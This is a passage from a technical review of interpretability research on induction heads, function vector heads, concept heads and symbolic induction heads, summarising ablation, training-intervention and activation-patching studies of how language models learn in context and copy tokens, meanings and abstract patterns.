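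Blocking attention patterns would help because it can disable induction in a head while leaving some of the head's other functions intact. Crosbie and Shutova did this and found large effects, but they did not check which of their heads also encoded tasks. A useful next experiment would be to block the induction pattern only in the heads that score highly on both measures, then test the model on tasks with and without the answer in the prompt.

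The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Foo and Bar tasks, retrieving a label from a similar example is a good strategy. Yin and Steinhardt used a broader mixture, in which some tasks require the model to supply a word from what it learned in training. For those, the model has to identify which task it is doing, and copying an earlier answer may only lead to errors.

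### Why the two measures give different answers

Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public training dataset. On this measure the order was reversed in all but the smaller models. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, though the margin shrank as model size increased.

Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 42 billion tokens of training text, 31.7% of tokens complete a pair that has already occurred in the same context, as "ley" does when it follows "urs" for the second time. An induction head can help predict all of these tokens, and repeated pairs become more common as a text goes on.

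Suppose copying can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and lowers the loss by 1.5 nats each time it succeeds. It then lowers the average loss by 0.15 nats at position 50 and 0.525 nats at position 500. The difference is 0.375 nats, nearly all of the 0.4 nats by which the loss typically falls between those positions. A function vector head contributes much less to this fall if the text rarely contains worked examples of a task, or if the head is as useful at position 50 as at position 500.

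Şahin and colleagues tested this explanation by recalculating the token-loss difference only for cases where copying a repeated pair could not predict the 50th or the 500th token. In an ordinary model, the sudden improvement early in training disappeared. The phase change in the token-loss difference therefore mostly reflects literal copying. If other kinds of in-context learning improve at the same time, this measure barely detects the improvement.

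In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference little more than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the 2022 ablations, in which small models clearly depended on induction heads. The discrepancy may arise partly because Yin and Steinhardt spared overlapping heads, and partly because the models differed, but a direct comparison is needed.

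### Induction heads that become function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt traced the two correlated scores through training by measuring the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and then gradually strengthened. Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had high prefix-matching scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

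The first of their two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. Models would learn the simpler induction mechanism first, use it to develop the better function vector mechanism, and then partly abandon it. This would explain the order in which the heads appear and why larger models can eventually lose their pure induction heads with little drop in few-shot accuracy. It does not explain the function vector heads that never had high prefix-matching scores.

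The one-way change is also weaker evidence than it seems. Induction heads form thousands of training steps before function vector heads do, so a head that develops both abilities will almost always have learned induction first, whether or not it needed induction to learn the other.

According to the second conjecture, function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their prefix-matching scores would then fall because they start attending to other things while still doing induction. This explains the correlation between the scores. But removing function vector heads with low prefix-matching scores also greatly harms in-context learning, which would be surprising if induction were an essential part of how they work.

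Few-shot accuracy begins to improve at about the time induction heads appear, long before function vector heads become strong. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads could be responsible for this early improvement. But many other things change in a model at that stage, so the timing doesn't establish the cause, just as it doesn't for the phase change. Yin and Steinhardt proposed interfering with induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

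### Training models to copy more

One way to interfere is to train a model on extra copying examples. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens into the training text. At the start of training, each natural passage had a 50% chance of following a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of the two kinds. The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and all versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

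Sabry and Belz write that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this better for the two smaller model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text formed strong induction heads in earlier layers than the others did. Among the highest-scoring heads in each of its layers, 12 had positive induction scores, compared with six in the model also trained on forward copying.

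The extra practice did not make the models better at learning from examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model with snippets came within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary model at every size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the alphabetically first item, the versions performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

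The researchers then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and measured accuracy on the simpler tasks. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the intact model. At each model size, the ordinary model lost the most accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary training, induction heads removed | Ordinary training, random heads removed | Forward copying practice, induction heads removed | Forward copying practice, random heads removed |
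|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism does not make a model depend on it. They suggest that the early practice may create several heads that can stand in for one another, which would make removing some of them matter less. The snippets also took the place of natural text and left the models somewhat worse at predicting it, which may have offset any benefit from the copying practice. The smallest model improved by 17% after random heads were removed, so the results may be noisy.

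Removing induction heads from the largest ordinary model clearly did more harm than removing random ones. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two experiments differ. Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of heads in every layer, which presumably meant one head per layer, since each layer has at most 24. In the 1-billion-parameter model, that would be 30 of 720 heads, and they did not spare function vector heads. Some of the tasks also require the model to pick out a word from the new item, which is a kind of copying.

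### Training models to copy less

Şahin and colleagues did the opposite. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters that learned nothing from predicting a token correctly or incorrectly when an induction head could have supplied it. If x_j is the token at position j, that position does not count towards the training loss whenever an earlier position i satisfies

(x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j)

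For example, the second "ley" does not count if "urs" and "ley" have already appeared together. The token remains in the text, so the model can still use it to predict later ones. The comparison model had the same architecture and training text, but every position counted.

The method worked well but not perfectly. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, while the modified model reached only 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens did not cause the difference. At the end of training, the modified model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

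This training penalizes the model for wrongly repeating earlier token pairs, and doesn't reward it for repeating them correctly. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier and follows it again, the loss excludes that position, so a correct prediction does not reduce the loss. If "Potter" follows instead, the position is included, and predicting "Dursley" increases the loss. Accordingly, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that induction would predict, compared with two in the ordinary model.

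Few-shot accuracy nevertheless persisted. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require a new answer rather than one copied from the text, with five worked examples per prompt. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one could still appear among the examples by chance, and the researchers therefore also used prompts that excluded it.

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Model with copying suppressed |
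|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second row probably overstates the modified model's ability. When none of the answers in the prompt is correct, a model that has learned not to repeat pairs avoids a mistake that the ordinary model tends to make. The result does not show that suppressing copying makes a model better at inferring tasks. The averages also combine very different results. On standard prompts, the modified model did better on four linguistic tasks (39.8% versus 30.3%) but far worse on three sentence-level tasks (9.4% versus 39.2%). Both models scored below 7% on translation.

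Even so, an ability that depended mainly on induction heads should have suffered much more. When the correct answer was absent from the examples, the two models also began to improve at about the same point in training. Two further training runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

A stricter version of the experiment also ignored pairs that resembled earlier ones, such as the same word with and without a preceding space. This excluded 52.5% of tokens and reduced the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences by 89%. On standard prompts, the model did worse than the ordinary one on 17 of the 24 tasks that showed a clear difference. When the correct answer was excluded, it did better on 16 of 26. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the loss of induction, because the model had also lost more than half of its training signal.

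These results count against the strong form of the first conjecture. Function vector heads developed in the modified model and remained important for its few-shot accuracy, so they do not require a full set of strong induction heads. A weaker form is still possible. When a model has induction heads, training may convert some of them into function vector heads because they already attend to useful places in the prompt.

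The experiment cannot rule out a small contribution from the induction that remained. Some prefix matching may persist because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. To investigate this, Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained model's layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads were untrained. A few heads may therefore have a slight tendency towards induction before training.

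More selective training could settle the matter. Şahin and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who found that giving some tokens more or less weight in training could make induction heads form sooner, later or not at all. Their model had only 3 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about few-shot learning in large models.

### What remains of the claim about role

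For small attention-only models, the 2022 claim still holds if in-context learning means the token-loss difference. For larger models, later ablations support a substantial role for induction heads by that measure but do not show that they account for most of it. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which shows which kind matters more but not whether induction heads account for more than half of the total. The shrinking gap makes it risky to assume that they do in models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

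The claim does not hold for few-shot accuracy in general. Induction heads seem important when the model has to find the answer in the prompt, as with the Foo and Bar labels. When the model has to produce a new answer, function vector heads matter more, and a model can learn to do this with far less induction than usual.

The way researchers identify function vector heads makes it difficult to defend the broader claim by counting them as a fuzzy kind of induction head. An induction head looks up a particular place in the text and copies from it, so its output should depend on the match. A function vector still works after averaging over many prompts, which removes most of the information about any particular match. The two mechanisms may share heads and parts of their development, but they do different things.

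All these ablations removed heads selected for literal matching on random tokens, which leaves a more serious gap in the evidence. The 2022 hypothesis also included heads that match passages by similarity. If some of those heads do poorly on random tokens, the ablations left them in place, and measuring their contribution to in-context learning requires a different test.

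## Copying words by meaning instead of by exact token

The two-layer circuit needs an exact match and copies one token at a time, so a head that continues a passage by similarity has to do more than this circuit can.

Translation is a problem for both matching and copying exact tokens. Suppose a text contains "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" and then the same sentence in German, "Das ist der größte Tempel, den ich je gesehen habe". When the model reaches "größte", there is no earlier "größte" to match. If the head attended to "temple" anyway, copying it would put an English word into the German sentence.

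Word order also causes trouble. Translated word for word, the German sentence ends with "I ever seen have". After "ich" the model needs the word for "ever", but the token after "I" in the English sentence is "'ve", so moving one token past the match finds the wrong word. A word and its translation can also take up different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "potatoes", which takes up two tokens in English and four in French.

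### The translation head of 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads in large models follow a looser rule. Given A* B* … A, the heads predict B, where A* and B* only have to resemble A and B, respectively, in the model's internal representations. The ordinary rule is the special case in which A* is identical to A and B* is identical to B.

As evidence, they showed individual heads from their 13-billion-parameter model. Given the temple sentence in English, French and German, one head attended from each word of a translation to roughly the words in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next. When a head copies a text verbatim, its attention moves forward one token at a time and forms a straight diagonal on a plot. This head's attention followed the diagonal only loosely because word order and token counts differed between the languages.

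The same head also passed the test on repeated random tokens, as did a head that copies literally:

| Head | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 21 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation head | 7 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The translation head was slightly better at finding the right position but much weaker at copying what it found. On the temple sentence, it sometimes attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of its translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output first. There are 33 layers after this head, and we would expect a low copying score if it passes on a meaning that other components turn into a German word.

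They claimed only that such heads make it plausible that induction heads explain a large part of in-context learning. They called the examples anecdotal, and without ablations we don't know whether the model's translations depend on this head. We also can't tell much from a few heads about how much in-context learning works this way.

Olsson and colleagues proposed two explanations for why the same head would copy both literally and by meaning. The head might run a general algorithm that reduces to literal copying when the text repeats exactly. Or it might copy literally when it reads the tokens directly, and by meaning when it reads the output of earlier layers that represent, for example, an English word and its French equivalent in the same way. They could not test either explanation in a model with MLPs.

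### A test for heads that carry whole words

Feucht and colleagues looked for such heads systematically. They started from psychologists' dual-route model of reading, in which people can read a word by sounding out its letters or by recognising it whole. Damage to the first route can cause *deep dyslexia*. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he understood the words but couldn't access their spelling. Feucht and colleagues asked whether language models also have two routes for copying, one for tokens and one for words.

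Their test uses words that the tokeniser splits. "Waxwing", the name of a bird, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The test has four steps:

1. The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by "w", "ax", "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens in its first half, so nothing in it suggests that "ax" comes next.
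3. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean run, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted run.
4. They measure how much the probability of "ax" rises at the following position.

The test works because of the one-position delay. At the last random token, a head that copies single tokens would supply "w", which the prompt already contains. A head that makes "ax" more probable must have carried information about the rest of the word, which later layers then fetched from the previous position.

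For a word with tokens c_1, c_2 and so on, the *concept copying score* of a head is

average over words of [P(c_2, with the head's output inserted) − P(c_2, without)]

The *token copying score* comes from the same procedure with a string of random tokens r_1, r_2 and so on in place of the word. It measures the immediate next token:

average over random strings of [P(r_1, with the head's output inserted) − P(r_1, without)]

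Feucht and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B on 1,024 names of people and things, such as "Paul Chambers". To check that high-scoring heads weren't just copying several arbitrary tokens at once, they measured the effect on r_2, the second random token. In every model, the largest effect on r_2 was at most a third of the largest effect for the names.

Individual heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B scored 0.0011, meaning it raised the probability of the right token by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head scored about a tenth of that. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that a model relies on those heads.

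The rankings of concept heads and token heads had little overlap. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. Across all heads, the two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, so a head that copies random tokens well is not especially likely to copy whole words.

### Attention to the end of the word

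The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Suppose a text repeats a phrase containing "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", and the model has reached the word before "windowpane" in the repeat. Token heads attend to "window" in the first occurrence, since it is the next token, while concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word. This makes sense because each position can draw only on tokens up to that point, so "ane" is the first position where the model has seen the whole word.

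Feucht and colleagues measured this with a *last-token matching score*, the average attention from the token before the repeated word to the final token of its first occurrence. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescaled the results to add up to one, which reduces the weight of tokens that a head attends to but that contribute little to its output. In Llama 2 7B, this score had a correlation of 0.44 with the concept copying score, and prefix matching had a correlation of 0.63 with the token copying score.

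The division between token heads and concept heads isn't absolute. The third-strongest token head in Llama 2 7B also attended to "ane", and some concept heads placed up to 20% of their attention on the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. A concept head can also split its attention within a word, because the model may already have predicted "windowpane" after processing "window" and "p".

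### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the heads are needed for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered vocabulary lists. A prompt might list ten French words and then their English translations, stopping just before the tenth. Other lists asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, including copies of random token strings. They left out any pair with the same first token from the lists that call for a different word, so literal copying could not give the right answer. Each task had 1,024 prompts. They ranked the heads by each score and removed the top ones by mean ablation.

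In Llama 2 7B, the two ablations had nearly opposite effects:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Little effect | Little effect |

This pattern is stronger evidence than a drop on one task would be. General damage to the model can't explain why removing the token heads spared translation and ruined the copying of random strings, though it might explain a drop in translation alone, since translation is harder than copying. The last row is consistent with two routes, either of which is enough to copy an English word. If both routes exist, removing both sets of heads at once should make that task fail as well.

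Without its token heads, a model may paraphrase a text that it would otherwise copy. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads, gave the model a literary sentence twice, and had it begin a third copy. The model kept most of the meaning but changed "in many cases" to "many times", moved one phrase and left out another. Given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8B wrote an equivalent single line of code.

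These are selected examples. In others, OLMo-2-7B changed the meaning of part of the sentence, and Pythia-6.9B added claims that weren't in it. Only Llama-3-8B correctly rewrote the code. The effect depends on how many heads are removed. Feucht and colleagues call 32 a "sweet spot", enough to disturb exact copying without stopping it altogether.

### Where the separation is weaker

The result is less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Removing its token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, though the model could still capitalise and copy English words fairly well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may not yet be fully separate in Pythia, because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. Pythia also differs from the other models in its data and design, so testing this would require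 following one model much further through training.

In OLMo-2-7B, removing the concept heads also reduced the model's ability to copy random tokens. The strongest token and concept heads overlapped more in OLMo and Pythia than in the Llama models, so the ablations probably removed some heads that do both kinds of copying.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Llama 2 7B with words of a fixed number of tokens, removing concept heads did less harm to translation from single-token French words. Token heads may help in these cases, because the last token of a single-token word is also the next token, so both kinds of head should attend to the same place. The difference between the two kinds of head was still visible for single-token words, but it was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

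### The word and its language

If concept heads copy meanings, their output should not depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with two prompts, one asking for a translation from Spanish to Italian and the other from Japanese to Chinese. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word. They took the outputs of the concept heads at the end of the Spanish prompt, where the new word was "niño" (child), and inserted them at the end of the Japanese prompt. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child" instead of translating the Japanese word.

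The effect was strongest with the top 80 concept heads, about 8% of the heads in Llama 2 7B. The researchers inserted the outputs again for each of the ten tokens the model generated. They accepted an answer if it contained the expected word or was part of it, a fairly generous standard.

Inserting the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one had the opposite effect, making the model translate the German word into English instead of Russian. When translating, the model therefore seems to use function vector heads for the output language and concept heads for the word, which would explain why removing either kind harms translation.

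The reversal did not work for every set of languages. Function vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt did not make the Japanese–Chinese prompt produce Italian. Among the combinations tested, concept heads worked worst where function vector heads worked best. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had by far the highest function vector score, although the correlation across all heads was weak. A single head may therefore contribute to both the word and the language of the output.

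### Reading meanings from the weights

The OV circuits of these heads provide separate evidence about what they copy. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B:

L = Σ W_OV^h, summed over the 80 heads

Multiplying a word's vector x by L extracts what these heads would normally copy from it. If that is the word's meaning, then related pairs of words should differ in the same way, for example

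L x(Athens) − L x(Greece) + L x(China) ≈ L x(Beijing)

With this transformation, the right word was the nearest neighbour 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. Token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as "code" is to "coding" as "dance" is to "dancing". Both kinds of head could turn a singular noun into a plural, but only token heads could make the corresponding change in verbs, which has more to do with grammar than meaning. On most tasks, either selected group did better than all the model's heads summed.

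Keeping only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 directions did not reduce accuracy, so a small part of the residual stream seems to be enough for these comparisons of meaning.

On their project page for the dual-route study, Feucht and colleagues apply the same kind of transformation to "inals", the second half of "cardinals". The result related to birds, Catholicism or sport, depending on the prompt. Neither "card" nor "inals" has any of these meanings on its own, so the heads must be copying information that earlier layers built from the whole word and its context.

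### Whether concept heads start out as token heads

OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B have public snapshots from training, so Feucht and colleagues could follow the four strongest heads of each kind. In OLMo, some of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

Token heads may form before concept heads only because models learn literal copying early, and the same caveat applies to the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt saw turn into function vector heads. The evidence that concept heads develop from token heads is suggestive at best, since only one of the two models shows a clear pattern.

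### Semantic induction heads

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "induction" in a broader sense. Its *semantic induction heads* attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word instead of the same word. If a text has mentioned a nice pen for writing, such a head could attend to "pen" and make "nice" or "writing" more likely.

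They studied InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 attention heads, on 1,000 passages whose annotations list how the things mentioned are related. For each related pair, they first checked whether a head's attention to the first word was more than 2.2 times its attention to any other token. They then converted the head's output into probabilities for the tokens that had already appeared, subtracted the average and set negative values to zero. With q for the results, the *relation index* is

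q(related word) / Σ q(each earlier token)

An index of 0.3 means that 30% of the increase went to the related word. Some heads came close to 0.3 for the links between a verb and its subject or object. When the researchers replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, always the tenth token, every head stayed below 0.1. For relations such as "part of" or "used for", they replaced the names of things with single letters so that the model could not rely on facts it had learned about those things in training. Between 5 and 15 heads stood out for each of the seven relations.

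Semantic induction heads are evidence that attention can pass on relations as well as copy tokens. But a head can score well on the relation index without completing any pattern, because the index doesn't require an earlier occurrence of the current token or of anything similar to it. These heads therefore aren't necessarily a fuzzy version of the two-layer circuit.

Ren and colleagues also compared when semantic induction heads appeared with three stages of in-context learning. Context began to lower the model's loss at the start of training. The model learned to follow the format of the examples after about 1.6 billion tokens, and to find the rule behind them after about 4 billion. The heads mainly appeared around this last stage. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

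### Matching by meaning

Under the 2022 hypothesis, heads find a similar passage and then copy a similar continuation. The experiments on concept heads mainly test the copying. In the vocabulary lists, the prompt stops after "10.", and the tenth French word also follows a "10.", so an exact match is enough to find it. The waxwing test also repeats the random tokens exactly. A model could therefore pass both tests by matching exact tokens and copying by meaning.

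*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides evidence about the matching in whole models, but not in individual heads. Each model answered questions about an item mentioned earlier in a long document that also contained three similar decoys. When the question used the item's own keyword, Mistral-7B was right about 90% of the time from 32,000 tokens away, and Llama-3.1-70B did equally well from 128,000. Other questions shared no content word with the item, such as a question about "the pet" when the text mentioned "the cat". The models answered at least 90% of these correctly from a thousand tokens away, but almost none from 32,000 or 128,000.

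Matching by meaning therefore works, but over a much shorter range. This may be partly because a match needs a larger margin to stand out in a longer text. Suppose an exact match scores 13 above all the other positions, and a match by meaning scores 7.5 above them. Among 1,000 positions, the exact match receives 99.8% of the attention and the match by meaning receives 64%. Among 32,000 positions, they receive 93% and 5%.

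Exact wording can matter at short range too. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined how Llama 2 7B repeats an item in a list of alternatives by looking at heads that Feucht and colleagues had found important for copying. Those heads attended to the repeated item most strongly when the second pair of alternatives had the same form in both sentences. But the study measured only where the heads attended, so it doesn't show that they need identical wording.

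### The same algorithm or a second mechanism

Concept heads broadly follow the two-layer account. They find where a passage occurred before, attend to what came next and pass it on. Much of the difference could come from their inputs. The induction head in a two-layer model receives only the tokens and the output of one layer of heads, while a concept head can use word meanings that several earlier layers have built. This is Olsson and colleagues' second explanation, and the "cardinals" example fits it well.

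But the connections can't be quite the same. A previous-token head moves information forward one position, which is enough for an induction head to find "window" from the word before it. A concept head attends to "ane", three positions after that word, so the information has to move further. Several previous-token heads in successive layers could relay it, or another head could move it directly to "ane". Feucht and colleagues measured where concept heads attend and what they carry, but did not trace how their keys form.

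An earlier finding makes the simple wiring even less likely. Some of the same researchers had reported that, in the early layers, the last token of a multi-token word seems to lose information about the tokens before it as the model converts the pieces into a word. The two-layer circuit depends on this kind of information about the previous token.

Concept heads also differ in their output. In the two-layer model, the induction head's output directly raises the logit of the next token, whereas a concept head supplies a meaning, and other components still have to choose the language and produce the tokens one by one. The two-layer account does not cover the work of those other components.

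It is also unclear how often one head copies both by meaning and by exact token. The 2022 translation head put 85% of its attention in the right place on random tokens, whereas the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues selected for attending to the next token reached about 20%. Differences between the models and the measures may explain some of the gap. Token copying scores also depend on how strongly a head copies, so a head that matches well but copies weakly, as the 2022 one did, might rank low among token heads.

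For now, copying by meaning is best described as the same general algorithm applied to words, carried out largely by different heads whose wiring is only partly known. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* warns against using one name for both a behaviour and a mechanism, since the simple mechanism is an incomplete account even of the two-layer model. The warning applies even more to concept heads, which researchers identify only by their behaviour. Patching individual connections into concept heads' keys would show whether they rely on previous-token heads.

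It is also unknown how much concept heads contribute to in-context learning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads may matter more broadly than token heads, but their ablations cover only vocabulary lists, where the prompt always contains the word to be copied or transformed. A broader test would measure the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy on varied tasks. It would also have to control for function vector heads, because the strongest concept head in both Llama models is also a function vector head.

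## Copying patterns and roles instead of words

A concept head can turn a word into its translation, but the prompt still has to contain a word with the right meaning. In *abstract copying*, the words and their meanings change each time, and only the pattern repeats.

### The pattern-matching head of 2022

Olsson and colleagues found an example in their 13-billion-parameter model. They filled four templates with random words and ended each line with a number for its template:

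| Template | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Month, animal | 0 | July bird: 0 |
| Month, fruit | 1 | June grape: 1 |
| Colour, animal | 2 | purple frog: 2 |
| Colour, fruit | 3 | blue pear: 3 |

To complete "January bird:", the model has to work out from earlier lines which number goes with a month and an animal. Exact matching is little help. The current token is the colon, which appears in every earlier line, so a head that matches only this token would attend to all the numbers equally. A head that matches both "bird" and the colon would find "July bird: 0", but also "grey bird: 2".

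One head attended mostly to the right lines. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although only "grey bird" shares a word with the new line. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions. If the templates are equally common, spreading attention evenly over the earlier numbers would put 25% on correct positions.

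That is still far less selective than exact matching can be. If seven of 28 earlier lines fit and the head attends only to the numbers, the right positions need to score only about 1.7 higher than the wrong ones to get 65% of the attention.

The same head scored highly on repeated random tokens (0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying), so it is an induction head by the ordinary definition. Its position in the model is unclear because the paper gives its layer as 8 in a table and 26 in the text. This matters because a head in layer 26 can use the results of many more earlier layers.

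In a model with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues could not tell whether this head runs one general matching algorithm or matches abstractly only when it reads the output of earlier layers. The same uncertainty applied to their translation head.

Researchers could help to separate the two by blocking what the earlier MLPs pass to this head while leaving its input from previous-token heads intact. If the head still copied random tokens but no longer recognised the templates, its abstract matching would depend on those MLPs. If it lost both abilities, a single algorithm would be more likely.

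The researchers also did not ablate this head, so we don't know whether the model needs it to choose the number. The nearest causal evidence comes from Crosbie and Shutova, who removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and found that accuracy fell on word pairs with a similar design.

### Patterns without familiar categories

A model learns in training that "July" is a month. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) built patterns from random tokens so that this kind of knowledge wouldn't help. In one prompt, the first line is "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the second is "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", and the third stops after "ks ^ ixe ^". The first two lines follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the rule were ABB, the answer would be "ixe".

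An ordinary induction head would go wrong here. Tokens such as "ilege" and "yi" came after earlier carets, but "ks" did not, and nothing in the first two lines resembles it. Llama-3.1 70B nevertheless gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples. Yang and colleagues explain this with three kinds of head, which work one after another:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each line. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" and copies its position in the line instead of its identity. The third item now carries the information that it repeats the first, which gives it the role A.
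2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the final caret attend to the third items of the earlier lines. They find role A there and predict that role A comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look for the token that has role A in the unfinished line. They attend to "ks" and copy it.

The first step relies on separating what a head matches from what it moves. If a_j is the attention that the third item gives to item j of its line, and v_j is a vector for position j, the head's output is roughly

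a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2

The weights depend on which tokens are the same, but the vectors contain nothing about the tokens themselves. In an ABA line, a_1 is close to 1 and the output is close to v_1, whether the repeated token is "iac" or "ptest". In an ABB line, the output is close to v_2.

The third step works only if the model has already marked "ks" as the token with role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a vector for the role to the residual stream at that token. Earlier work found that language models similarly link entities to their attributes by giving both the same identifying vector.

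### Testing the three stages

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to distinguish roles from tokens. They paired prompts that had the same answer but different rules:

| Rule | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Suppose we copy a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output represents the token "ks", nothing should change, because "ks" is the answer to both. If it represents role B, the model should switch to "ixe", the B of the ABA prompt. The score for a head is the change in

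logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks"

If this difference rises from −6 to −4, the head scores 2. To find retrieval heads, the researchers instead paired two prompts with the same rule and swapped the tokens in the unfinished line.

The effects appeared in the predicted layers and positions. Patching role information mattered in early layers at the third item of each line, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patching token information mattered in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads had statistically significant effects, and on average these heads attended to the expected positions.

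The outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained some information about the particular tokens. But a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so at least part of the output represents the rule the same way regardless of the tokens.

The researchers then removed heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed heads at random instead, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads. This is good evidence that the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task. But the task uses random tokens arranged in rows, so the result doesn't show what these heads do in ordinary text.

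Nine of the 13 models in the study were Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine solved the task almost perfectly when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. The other four, GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 does have ordinary induction heads, so literal induction is not enough for this task.

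Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string analogies, which move forwards or backwards through the alphabet, and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But the heads were not always the same. A head's scores on the earlier task and on letter-string analogies were moderately to highly correlated, whereas its scores on verbal analogies had low or negative correlations with both.

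### How symbolic induction heads find their match

An ordinary induction head matches the current token with the token before the attended position. The symbolic version might do the same with roles, attending to an item that came after an earlier instance of the current role. Or it might attend to items in the same position in earlier lines, such as the third item in each.

The rules ABA and ABB can't separate these possibilities, so the researchers added longer ones, such as AABA and ABCB. The fourth item in AABA and the third item in ABCB both follow a B, so they should have similar keys if the heads' keys encode the previous role. If the keys encode position, the fourth item in AABA should instead have a key similar to that of the fourth item in ABCB. The keys and queries encoded mainly position.

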